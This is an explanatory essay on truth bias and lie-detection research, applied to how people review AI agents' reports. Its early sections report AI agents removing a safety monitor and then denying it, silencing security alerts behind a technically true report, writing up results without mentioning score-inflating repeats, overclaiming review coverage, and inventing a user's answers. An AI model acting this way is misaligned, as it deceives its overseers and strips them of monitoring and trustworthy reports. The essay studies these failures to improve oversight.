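# Human truth bias and the review of AI outputs

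## Truth bias and the human review of AI outputs

Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages honest whether or not they are. Researchers measure it as the share of all messages that people judge honest. Timothy Levine, who studies communication at the University of Oklahoma, reports in *Deception and Deception Detection* that this share has always been above one half in his experiments. He does not consider the tendency a defect. Most of what people tell one another is honest, and conversation would be slow if listeners stopped to doubt each remark. The drawback is that they occasionally believe a lie. In experiments, people distinguish lies from truths with just under 54% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

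Truth bias matters for the supervision of AI systems because much of that work involves people reading what the systems write and deciding whether to accept it. These reviewers often have little evidence besides the AI's own account. Levine's findings come from people judging other people, so researchers have to test separately whether they hold when the speaker is an AI.

### Two cases from October 2026

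In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its own agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, running commands and editing files. This one, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, was migrating a program inside the company, and according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), it removed the monitor to match a reference version of the code. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that Astra first said the work was done, without mentioning the monitor in its summary. The user then asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, and Astra answered that it had not.

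The user's question evidently came from a doubt, which they could resolve only by checking the code, not by relying on another statement from the agent. Even the test results would have been unreliable, because the migration had replaced the test that ensured monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent.

On October 3, a different agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, silenced alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Its researcher had told it not to post anything in Slack, the workplace chat service, and it later reported only that it had sent no messages. This was true, but it gave the researcher no hint that the alerts were off.

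The other case comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI training. Neither came close, and the better attempt, Sol's, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after an adjustment for how much it slowed training.

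The agents' write-ups would have given readers a different impression. Both agents had struggled to make progress and repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats briefly, and only for some of its measurements, while Sol did not mention them. Both described their methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". They leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent, although the transcripts show that both agents had recognized that the repeats would inflate their scores. The researchers found this out by going through each result, which is much of the work that an automated researcher is supposed to save.

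### What reviewers can and cannot see

Human judgment affects a model most directly in preference training. Raters compare the model's answers to the same prompt, and training then adjusts the model to produce more of what they prefer. Raters can see the prompt and the answers, but they have to check elsewhere to learn whether a cited study exists or a piece of code runs. The model learns from their mistakes, so the effect of a mistake extends beyond the answer being rated. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make models more sensitive to what graders appear to reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

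People who test models usually have more evidence to work with. They set the task, so they may know the right answer beforehand, and they can often read the transcript, which records every command the agent ran and every result it got back. Some transcripts also include the model's written reasoning, but Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which such explanations left out what had driven the answer. Testers who get only the finished product have much less evidence. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that university researchers, working with US national laboratories, found integrity defects in 114 of the 135 papers they assessed, all written by AI agents. The article presents the result as evidence of the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

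Ordinary users mostly learn about an agent's work from its final report. Smyth and colleagues tested how well these reports match the work by giving twelve models five review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's context window, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers then compared the report with the transcript. They were lenient in counting a file as read, requiring only one line found nowhere else in the material. Even so, the agent left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either claimed full coverage or did not disclose the gap.

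The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. A user who saw only the report could not have told a thorough review from a partial one without opening the transcript or redoing some of the work.

These jobs were built for an experiment, so the figures should not stand in for everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling, meaning flagrant or consequential misstatements of what the agent had achieved, in 1.8% of the sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat. The experiment counted any undisclosed gap in a long review, while the 1.8% covers only the worst misstatements across all sorts of work. Together, the two results give a sense of how widely the base rate can vary (the share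 of all messages under review that are false or deceptive).

Approving an agent's actions differs from other kinds of review because the decision comes before the work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an arrangement in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it runs a command or modifies a file. The user sees the proposed command but not its effects, and may barely remember the steps that led to it. Anthropic observes that people who are asked often enough stop paying close attention, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Fatigue may not fully explain this rate, because automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, could lead users to approve prompts even when they are not fatigued.

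Many users stop approving individual actions. CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, reposted Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, though experienced users also interrupt it more often. Anthropic has since made automated checking of actions the default on several subscription plans. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, still recommends human approval for consequential actions because automated monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

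### Falsehood, error and deception

A reviewer deciding whether to trust a statement may be asking whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, or whether the speaker means to mislead. The answers tend to go together in everyday talk, but they often differ for AI outputs. A model that gives the wrong date for a battle because its training data had the wrong date has made a false statement without lying. The GPT-6.1 Sol agent's report about messages was both true and misleading.

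One session in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* falls somewhere in between. An agent restored a missing link to a website's sidebar and listed it under the heading "Verified working", although the page was behind a login that the agent could not get past. The link may well have been there, since the agent had added it to the code and the new version had gone live, but the agent's claim to have checked was false.

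Most research on lie detection concerns whether speakers believe what they say and whether they intend to deceive. Typical experiments ask people to tell honest speakers from liars and rarely include speakers who are sincerely wrong. Truth bias in the strict sense is therefore a bias toward judging speakers honest. A finding that people seldom suspect lies suggests that they will have one less reason to check an AI's output. It does not by itself show that they will accept mistakes, because someone can believe an AI is perfectly honest and still check its arithmetic.

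Judging an AI's intent is harder still, even for its developer. ABC News reports that OpenAI has said its two agents may have shown what it calls "benign" over-persistence. According to Zorz, the company wants to find out whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to evade it. Zorz adds that it plans to rerun agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet. If it cannot determine intent from the full record, a user reading a summary is unlikely to be able to.

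Researchers who measure misreporting on a large scale mostly avoid the question. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, and they infer nothing about intent. The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* tests whether a user reading only the agent's prose would get a wrong picture of the work when the agent's own records contained the accurate one. What the records contained is a sensible substitute for what the agent believed, because this test excuses an agent that had no way of knowing better, and researchers don't have to decide what, if anything, a model believes. Under the rubric, evidence of intent affects only the severity grade.

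A reviewer who checks the truth of an output one sentence at a time can miss many omissions. In the file-review experiment, Claude Opus 5 never kept silent about an incomplete review, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made such a claim in about 10% of its incomplete runs and kept silent about the gap in 66%. A reader who verified each statement about coverage would have caught Opus 5 often and Grok-4.6 seldom, even though Grok-4.6 would have misled that reader more often.

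Reviewers can catch a false claim when it contradicts something they already know. In another session from the real-world study, an agent used a broken tool to ask its user sixteen questions and got an empty reply each time. It invented the answers, recorded them as the user's decisions and saved the file for other agents to rely on. The user noticed at once and asked where the answers had come from. People can usually tell without help that they never made a decision, but most of an agent's report concerns work that the user did not watch.

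### Perceptive reviewers and suspicious ones

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise, classifies each decision by whether the output was false and whether the reviewer rejected it.

| | Reviewer rejects it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **False output** | Hit | Miss |
| **Sound output** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of false outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these two rates, is how well the reviewer separates false outputs from sound ones, regardless of how suspicious the reviewer is in general. The criterion (c), calculated from the same rates, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting an output.

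The standard way to calculate d′ and c is to convert each rate to a z-score, its position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% about −1.28. Then d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), and c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. A reviewer who rejects false and sound outputs equally often has a d′ of zero, however many they reject. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards accepting outputs.

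Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people each review 100 reports, half of them false. A suspicious reviewer rejects 45 of the false reports and 25 of the sound ones. A trusting reviewer rejects 25 of the false reports and 5 of the sound ones. Each gets 70 decisions right and has a d′ of about 1.28, so they are equally good at telling false reports from sound ones. They differ in their criteria, which are about −0.64 for the suspicious reviewer and +0.64 for the trusting one. As a result, the trusting reviewer accepts 25 false reports and the suspicious one accepts 5, a difference that their shared accuracy of 70% does not show.

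Suppose the same two people review 1,000 reports, 20 of them false, which is close to the rate of severe overselling in the SWE-chat sessions. If their hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, the suspicious reviewer's accuracy drops to about 51% and the trusting reviewer's rises to about 89%. Someone who accepted every report unread would be 98% accurate but catch none of the false ones. Levine makes a similar point about lie detection. People judge truths more accurately than lies, so their average accuracy hides the difference and changes with the proportion of lies in the sample.

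Acceptance rates need the same care. A reviewer with a strong truth bias will accept nearly everything, and so will an excellent reviewer whose agent nearly always proposes something safe. Anthropic notes that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so we cannot tell from the 97% approval rate which kind of reviewer is approving them. Hyrax, a software vendor whose blog relays Anthropic's data, compares this rate with the 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans that users reject, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve prompts by reflex. That may be right, but plans may also be faulty more often than single commands are, and people can reject a plan merely because they would have done the job differently.

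Hyrax describes a test in which human testers caught 143 of 1,053 commands known to be dangerous, a hit rate of 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The testers presumably knew as much about dangerous commands at the end of a session as at the start, so ignorance alone cannot explain the drop. They may have stopped reading the prompts properly, which would lower their sensitivity, or they may have kept reading them properly but become more willing to approve, which would raise their criterion. Distinguishing these explanations requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from the same sessions.

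## Why people believe what they are told

Psychologists disagree about why truth bias exists. They disagree partly about whether people who accept a false statement ever considered rejecting it, which matters for making reviewers more careful. Levine thinks people usually don't consider that they might be hearing a lie. Daniel Gilbert argued that people cannot understand a statement without at least briefly accepting it. Chris Street sees belief as a reasonable guess from context. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues argue that people check what they hear more than the other accounts imply.

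### Honesty as the default

Levine set out truth-default theory in full in a 2014 paper. Targow (2020), a defense lawyer, used it in a California murder appeal, arguing in *Appellant's Second Supplemental Brief* that jurors who had not yet heard the defense's opening statement had no context for doubting a prosecution witness.

The theory starts from the observation that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. In a nationally representative survey of 1,000 people, the most common number of lies reported for the past 24 hours was zero. Researchers have since found the same lopsided pattern in Britain, the Netherlands and American high schools. People also tend to lie only when they have a reason. In three experiments that Levine's 2014 paper summarizes, people were almost always honest when the truth served their goals, and often lied when it conflicted with them.

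Listeners presume honesty. Levine calls this the truth-default, the state of taking a message as honest without considering that it might not be. Often listeners never think about deception. Sometimes they do, but they find too little evidence of it and go back to believing. The truth-default is one explanation of truth bias, but the two are not the same. Researchers usually measure truth bias by asking people to judge honesty, which prompts them to consider the possibility of a lie. Levine therefore expects people to believe others even more readily in everyday life than in experiments.

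David Clare, working with Levine, tested whether people think about deception unprompted (Clare, 2019, *Documenting the Truth-Default*). Participants heard true and false messages, some plausible and some not, either face to face or on video. Some then judged the messages' honesty first, while others first listed what they had been thinking. Of those who listed their thoughts before being asked about honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned honesty or deception.

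People may not write down every passing doubt, so the 5% figure could be too low. But *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021) gives an example that does not depend on what people write down. Psychologists often have research assistants pose as ordinary participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them, so accuracy at detecting this lie is close to zero.

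According to Levine, it takes a trigger to move someone out of the truth-default. His 2014 paper names five, and he says there may be others:

- The speaker has an apparent motive to lie.
- The speaker comes across as dishonest.
- The message contradicts itself.
- The message conflicts with something the listener knows.
- A third party warns of deception.

A strong enough trigger makes the listener suspicious, and the listener then looks for evidence. According to Levine, it takes less to make a listener suspicious than to convince them that the speaker lied. A listener who is suspicious but not convinced suspends belief, and eventually returns to the truth-default if they find no good evidence of a lie. Many lies come to light only much later, through a confession or outside evidence.

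Motive is a more reliable trigger than demeanor. How honest most speakers seem has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, people believed almost all confessions but doubted denials more often, presumably because a guilty person has a reason to deny and an innocent one seldom has a reason to confess.

As a graduate student, Levine ran an experiment with Steve McCornack in which even the participants they had made most suspicious still leaned towards belief. He recalls in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, a page on his website, that he first attributed this to flawed or lazy thinking. He now considers the truth-default adaptive, partly because lies are much rarer in ordinary life than in a typical lie-detection experiment, where they make up half the messages.

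In *When to believe lies*, Levine argues that people could not communicate or cooperate effectively without the truth-default. Some evolutionary theorists reason that humans must have evolved to detect lies because they evolved to tell them. Levine believes deterrence is a more efficient solution. Parents, religions and legal systems discourage lying, which leaves listeners with fewer lies to detect. He had planned to call his theory "Truth Bias Theory" but dropped the word "bias" because it sounded negative.

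Street (2015), in *ALIED*, objects that truth-default theory describes better than it predicts. Because the list of triggers is open-ended, a researcher can decide after the fact that whatever led to a judgment of lying was a trigger. This is a fair criticism of the triggers, but it has less force against Clare's experiment, which could have shown that people think about deception all the time.

### Accepting in order to understand

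Levine's theory draws on earlier work by Gilbert, who made a stronger claim. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) contrasted two old ideas about belief. Descartes thought that people first hold a statement in mind without taking a position on it, and then decide whether it is true. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement includes accepting it, and that rejecting it is an extra step.

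Gilbert and his colleagues compared the mind to a library. A librarian could put blue tags on nonfiction and red tags on fiction, so that a book without a tag is one that nobody has read yet. Or the librarian could save work by tagging only the fiction, but then a new novel looks like nonfiction until someone tags it. On the Spinozan account, the mind uses the second system. Both systems give the same results once the librarian has finished, so the researchers had to interrupt the work to tell them apart.

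In their first experiment, 35 students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", which they believed were definitions of words in the Hopi language. After most of the statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone then interrupted the students, and they had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, they correctly identified 55% of the true statements when they had not been interrupted and 58% when they had. For false statements, interruption lowered the figure from 55% to 35%.

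Interruption also raised the share of false statements that the students remembered as true, from 21% to 33%, although this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When the students misjudged statements that had not appeared before, they called them false more often than true, which counts against the possibility that they simply guessed "true" whenever they were unsure.

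In the second experiment, students watched videos of smiling men and learned, either before or after seeing each face, whether the man's happiness was genuine. Interruption reduced correct identification of false smiles from 65% to 35%, and warning students before they saw the face did not help. In the third experiment, which used facts about an imaginary animal called a glark, merely reading a false statement quickly made people more likely to judge it true moments later.

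Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993), in *You can't not believe everything you read*, tested whether people would act on information they could have rejected. As Peters (2017) describes the set-up in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, participants read crime reports with true statements in black and false ones in red, and some had to search for digits while they read the false statements. These distracted readers recommended harsher sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse than when they made it sound milder, but readers without the extra task did not. Another experiment in the series used time pressure instead of distraction, and people again relied on false information when judging how much they liked a college student.

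These results would worry anyone who reviews text in a hurry, but later experiments cast doubt on the Spinozan explanation. One problem is that readers knew nothing about twyrins, so they had no grounds of their own for rejecting the statements. In *You don't have to believe*, Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann used statements about familiar things, such as "Soft soap is edible". According to Peters, distraction did not make people accept false statements when they already had strong beliefs about the subject.

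Richter and colleagues flashed up three-word sentences, one word at a time, and asked people whether the last word was spelled correctly. People were slower and made more mistakes when a false sentence ended in a correctly spelled word or a true sentence ended in a misspelled one. They had apparently checked the truth of the sentences very quickly, although nobody had asked them to.

Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, repeated the Hopi experiment with claims about the real world. For plausible claims, they found the same pattern as Gilbert, in which people mistook false statements for true more often than true statements for false. For implausible claims, they found the opposite. If people accepted every statement before assessing it, an interruption should not have made them err towards disbelief.

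Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) tested whether people accept a statement when they have no information about whether it is true. As Peters describes it, participants saw a face with a statement about the person, such as that he thinks things turn out for the best. The researchers said the statement was true, said it was false, or said nothing about its truth. A word such as "optimist" then appeared, and participants had to decide quickly whether it was an English word. They were faster when they had been told the statement was true than when they had been told nothing about its truth. On the Spinozan account, they should have been equally fast in both cases, because they would have accepted the statement in both.

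Peters adds that Gilbert's experiments cannot show what happens when people are not under mental strain. People may take no position on a statement until they are overloaded, and only then accept it. *Belief*, a recent philosophical paper, defends the Spinozan account by arguing that information accepted under such strain works as real belief because people go on to reason from it. Still, the claim that people always accept a statement first now looks too strong. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that people who are distracted or rushed, and who know little about a subject, often come away believing false statements about it.

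### Guessing from context

Street agrees that people usually believe what they hear, but he does not think they do so by default. He argues in his adaptive lie detector account that people rely first on information about the particular statement, such as its level of detail or a confession. When they can learn little from this, they use what they know about similar situations, for example that most people are honest or that salespeople often lie. On this account, truth bias is a sensible guess when most statements are honest and few liars give themselves away.

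The same reasoning can produce a lie bias. If people expect most speakers to lie, and have no better evidence, they should guess that the next speaker is lying. Street cites research in which police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tended to judge that people were lying. He also cites evidence that people can judge someone to be lying as quickly and easily as they judge someone to be honest, which would be surprising if disbelief always took extra effort.

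Street and his colleague Daniel Richardson tested the idea that truth bias is a guess by letting some people answer "unsure." People who had to choose between "lie" and "truth" showed the usual truth bias, but those who could also answer "unsure" showed less. Some of the people who choose "truth" in ordinary experiments may therefore have no firm belief. Street recommends that organizations let people say "unsure" when they judge honesty, but he cautions that less biased judgments are not necessarily more accurate.

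Street and Levine both expect people's accuracy to rise with the share of honest messages in ordinary conditions. They disagree about settings where people expect lies and have few other clues. Street predicts that accuracy in those settings will rise with the share of lies, while Levine expects truth bias to lower accuracy as lies become more common in any setting.

The evidence on reversal is mixed. Levine's experiments have always shown truth bias, and in a 2021 commentary he notes that warning people about deception reduces truth bias without removing it. Street acknowledges that making people suspicious sometimes only weakens their truth bias, perhaps because they combine the suspicion with a general belief that people are honest. Long experience with liars may change someone's expectations more than a warning at the start of an experiment.

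Street also admits that his account does not explain how people combine several clues, and that they do not always use the best ones. In one experiment he discusses, people who knew what incentive each speaker had to lie were almost perfectly accurate, but accuracy fell to just under 80% when they could also watch the speakers' behavior. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* reports that people who lied more were more suspicious of others, and that a statistical model that ignored the judge's own lying detected lies better than people did. This is a further difficulty for Street's account, because someone adapting well to the situation would have paid more attention to the evidence about the other player.

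### Checking the claim and its source

Sperber and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that being very gullible would have been too harmful for people. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and listeners would eventually do better to stop listening. Communication has survived, so people must have some way of filtering out bad information. Levine starts from much the same problem but emphasizes what discourages speakers from lying, while Sperber and colleagues emphasize how listeners protect themselves.

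On their account, vigilance involves comparing a claim with what one already believes and considering whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, adds that people can also weigh arguments, so a good argument may persuade them of something that first seemed implausible. He thinks people are more prone to reject true information than to fall for false information.

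The experiments by Richter and Vorms support the idea that people check whether information is plausible. Research on children supports the idea that people also consider its source. Street describes studies in which young children assumed that characters who did something bad were liars, but children as young as four used better evidence when they had it. The review *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way* concludes that people can reject information spontaneously.

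Clare's experiment poses a problem for this view because hardly anyone mentioned deception, even though some of the messages were implausible. Sperber and his colleagues could reply that much of the checking is unconscious. If so, a list of conscious thoughts would be a poor test of their account, but how often people check would also remain an open question. *Belief* argues that people often accept claims without considering how plausible they are or how reliable the source is.

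How much a person generally trusts others seems to be a poor guide to how readily they will accept a claim. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025), in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, ran three studies in which a total of 679 people judged hard-to-assess statements, such as whether drinking alcohol lowers body temperature. Trusting people were no more likely to call the statements true, even when they came up in a courtroom setting. The researchers also cite work by Levine and colleagues that found more truth bias among trusting people, so the question is not settled, but choosing reviewers who say they are distrustful may accomplish little.

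### When a claim becomes familiar

Repetition can make a statement more believable without adding any evidence for it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found that repetition raised ratings of truth by 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which they describe as a small effect. The effect varied a good deal between studies, depending partly on what people had to do when they first saw the statement and on whether they had clues about whether it was true.

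A common explanation is fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Repeated statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Bertram and colleagues note that clear fonts and simple sentences can have a similar effect. The fluency explanation is compatible with Street's account, because he allows that people may rely on a feeling of familiarity when they have forgotten the context. It is harder to reconcile with vigilance, since hearing a source repeat itself is no reason to believe it more.

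Most of these experiments use trivia statements, so the size of the effect may differ for technical reports. But a coding agent could easily repeat an unsupported claim in its progress notes, its description of the changes and its final summary. By the third time, a reviewer might find the claim more convincing just because it is familiar.

### Reviewing an AI that is usually right

All four accounts imply that a reviewer will accept most of what an AI reports if it writes fluently, is usually correct and has no visible motive to lie. They differ on why this happens and on what would make the reviewer more careful.

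If Levine's theory carries over to AI, most of the usual triggers for suspicion will be missing. The reviewer sees no motive to deceive, and a polished report does not seem dishonest or contradict itself. The remaining triggers are a conflict with something the reviewer knows and a warning from someone else. Without evidence of deception, even a suspicious reviewer would go back to believing the report, so the review process would have to provide some. Levine argues that believing by default is adaptive because people rarely lie and social penalties discourage lying, but we can't infer from either fact how often a particular AI system will mislead its users.

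On the Spinozan account, the conditions in which people read matter more. A reviewer who answers messages while reading a report, or who has thirty seconds to approve it, would accept false claims and lack the time or attention to reject them. Knowing in advance that the AI makes mistakes would not prevent this, if Gilbert's second experiment is a good guide. Uninterrupted time would help, and the experiments by Richter and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the subject would too, which is a reason to give reports to reviewers who know the field.

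On Street's account, the reviewer would learn from experience that the AI is usually right and accept its claims whenever the report offered few clues. This would work well until the situation changed. If the AI moved from routine jobs to much harder ones, its reports might contain more false claims than the reviewer had learned to expect. Accurate information about the new error rate should make the reviewer more suspicious, and an "unsure" button would show how many approvals had been guesses.

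If Sperber and Mercier are right, reviewers will catch claims that clash with what they know, as the user did when an agent invented sixteen answers on their behalf. Plausible falsehoods on unfamiliar subjects would be much harder to catch. The AI's record would make it seem competent, and reviewers would have no obvious reason to doubt its intentions. A reviewer exercising ordinary vigilance could therefore still accept a believable report of tests the AI had never run.

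## How often people catch lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, about 40 people each judge 16 strangers, who each speak for just under a minute. Half of the messages are lies, and the judges have to decide immediately which ones. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished documents that reported such experiments, the earliest from 1941. In total, 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages without training, polygraphs or other aids.

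The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. This difference is called the veracity effect. It follows from truth bias, because people who lean towards believing everyone will be right about honest speakers more often than about liars. The judges believed the other 53% of the lies, so with equal numbers of truths and lies, they judged about 57% of all messages honest.

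### Sensitivity and criterion

We can use the same rates to separate poor discrimination from reluctance to call anyone a liar. If we count a verdict of "lie" as a rejection, the judges had a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%. The z-scores are about −0.08 and −0.28, so d′ is about 0.20 and c is about 0.18. The positive c reflects truth bias. The d′ is very low; by comparison, the two invented reviewers in the first section, who were right 70% of the time, had a d′ of 1.28.

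Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group of judges and got a slightly higher average, 0.24. They calculated that judges with this d′ and no bias would score at most 54.8%, compared with the 54.5% that the same groups actually scored. When half the messages are lies, removing people's truth bias would therefore barely improve their accuracy, because they would catch more lies but also doubt more truths.

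The paper also reports a d of about 0.40, which is easy to confuse with d′. Here d is the difference in perceived honesty between truths and lies, divided by a standard deviation that in most cases measured how much the judges differed from one another. If everyone in a class scores between 53% and 55% on a true-or-false test, d will be large because the scores vary so little. The class is clearly doing better than guessing, although nobody knows much. By this measure, lie detection ranks above about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. The 0.40 is good evidence that people have some ability to detect lies, but it doesn't mean the ability is useful.

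### When lies are rare

The even split between truths and lies is convenient for researchers but unusual in life. Levine's *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind, concentrating on truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of using 50–50 base rates so widely. Levine had already worked out with Hee Sun Park how accuracy should change with the base rate. The Park–Levine model is a weighted average:

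accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Suppose reviewers with the average rates from the meta-analysis read 1,000 reports, of which 10 are false. Their accuracy would be (0.61 × 0.99) + (0.47 × 0.01), or about 61%. The table compares this with an even split of true and false reports.

| | 500 false, 500 sound | 10 false, 990 sound |
|---|---|---|
| False reports caught | 235 | about 5 |
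| False reports accepted | 265 | about 5 |
| Sound reports challenged | 195 | about 386 |
| Sound reports accepted | 305 | about 604 |
| Overall accuracy | 54% | about 61% |

Accuracy rises by seven points although the reviewers are no better at their job. They still miss about half of the false reports, and they now wrongly challenge about 386 sound ones. Only about one in 80 of their challenges would be justified with 10 false reports in 1,000, compared with more than half if false and sound reports were evenly split.

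These are laboratory rates for human speakers, and the example only illustrates the arithmetic. Real reviewers would be unlikely to keep challenging 39% of reports after finding that nearly all of those they challenged were sound. If they challenged only 5% of the sound reports while their d′ stayed at 0.20, they would challenge about 50 sound reports and be 94% accurate, but they would catch fewer than one of the 10 false reports on average. Reviewers with so little sensitivity can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

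In experiments, accuracy rises with the share of honest messages. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) varied this share in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 people. Accuracy rose in a straight line each time, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it. The average correlation was 0.61.

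Burgoon disputed the model in *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison of the Park-Levine Probability Model* (2015) and defended interpersonal deception theory, which treats deception as an exchange in which speaker and listener keep adjusting to each other. According to *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory*, a reply to her, the two sides disagree about whether listeners are sensitive to a speaker's honesty and whether interaction changes the effect of the base rate. The meta-analysis gives her position little support. In experiments that directly compared people in a conversation with onlookers, those in the conversation were not significantly better at telling lies from truths, and they were more inclined to think the speaker honest.

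Bond and DePaulo add that liars also have a sense of where people are suspicious and, if they can choose, should lie where people are most trusting. No formula with fixed rates can account for this.

### Why accuracy is low and hardly varies

Accuracy varies little between studies around the average of 54%. Among 292 groups of judges, the best scored 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one in seven scored above 60%. The extreme scores came from experiments with few judgments, as one would expect if they were mostly luck. After allowing for chance, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the true standard deviation between studies was 4.5 percentage points.

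Average accuracy is low partly because lying leaves few visible signs. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) cites a review of 158 possible cues, such as avoiding eye contact, which found that nearly three quarters had no relation to deception and most of the others were only weakly related. People also have wrong ideas about what liars do, but this seems to matter less. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) traced the low accuracy mainly to the weakness of the cues. People tend to rely more on the more informative cues, but even those are weak signs of deception.

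Bogaard and colleagues tested whether knowing the better cues helps people judge statements. They asked 246 people about 17 features of what speakers say, including coherence and the amount of detail, and then had each person judge eight statements. On average, participants answered correctly for 5.5 of the 17 features. Those who knew more gave slightly higher credibility ratings to true statements (r = 0.14), but their knowledge had essentially no relationship with how they rated lies (r = 0.01). Whether people read, heard or watched the statements made no significant difference. Bond and DePaulo found transcripts about as good as video with sound, while silent video was worse. People who review written reports are therefore not obviously better or worse placed to catch lies than people who listen to a speaker.

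Levine thinks people do better than chance, despite having so little to go on, because a small share of people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while everyone else lies well enough to pass. Suppose 13 liars in every 100 are so transparent that everyone catches them, and judges can't read anyone else, so they call 39% of other speakers liars at random. Judges would then catch the 13 transparent liars and about 34 of the other 87, or 47 in all. Both the 39% and the 47% match the meta-analysis. The calculation doesn't prove that Levine is right, because many liars who each give away a little could produce the same numbers.

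The variation between speakers does favor his account. Levine, Daiku and Masip (2021) cite an estimate that speakers differ about seven times as much as judges do. They also reanalyzed an experiment in which 50 people each answered eight questions, lying in half of their answers, and judged one another's answers. Over 19,348 judgments, people were right 55% of the time and judged 63% of the answers honest. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points between judges and 8 points between speakers.

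Levine calls speakers "matched" if they seem as honest as they are. Mismatched speakers include smooth liars and awkward people who tell the truth, and most judges get them wrong. In a large sample, matched and mismatched speakers nearly cancel out, leaving accuracy a little above chance. An experiment with only a few speakers may by luck include too many of one kind, which could explain some of the surprising results in this field.

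Bond and DePaulo offer another reason why people accept so many lies. People find their own lies easy to excuse but think of liars in general as wicked and tormented by guilt. Few liars look tormented, and an honest person who is afraid of not being believed may fit the description better. In studies that used silent video, judges believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to be convincing and 47% of those who did.

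### Professionals

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors meet more liars than college students do, but they are not clearly better at recognizing them. Bond and DePaulo found 20 comparisons in which professionals and other people judged the same messages. The difference in accuracy was close to zero and slightly favored the amateurs (d = −0.025, 95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055). Across the whole literature, professionals were somewhat more skeptical, judging 52% of messages honest compared with 56% for everyone else, but their accuracy was still below 55%.

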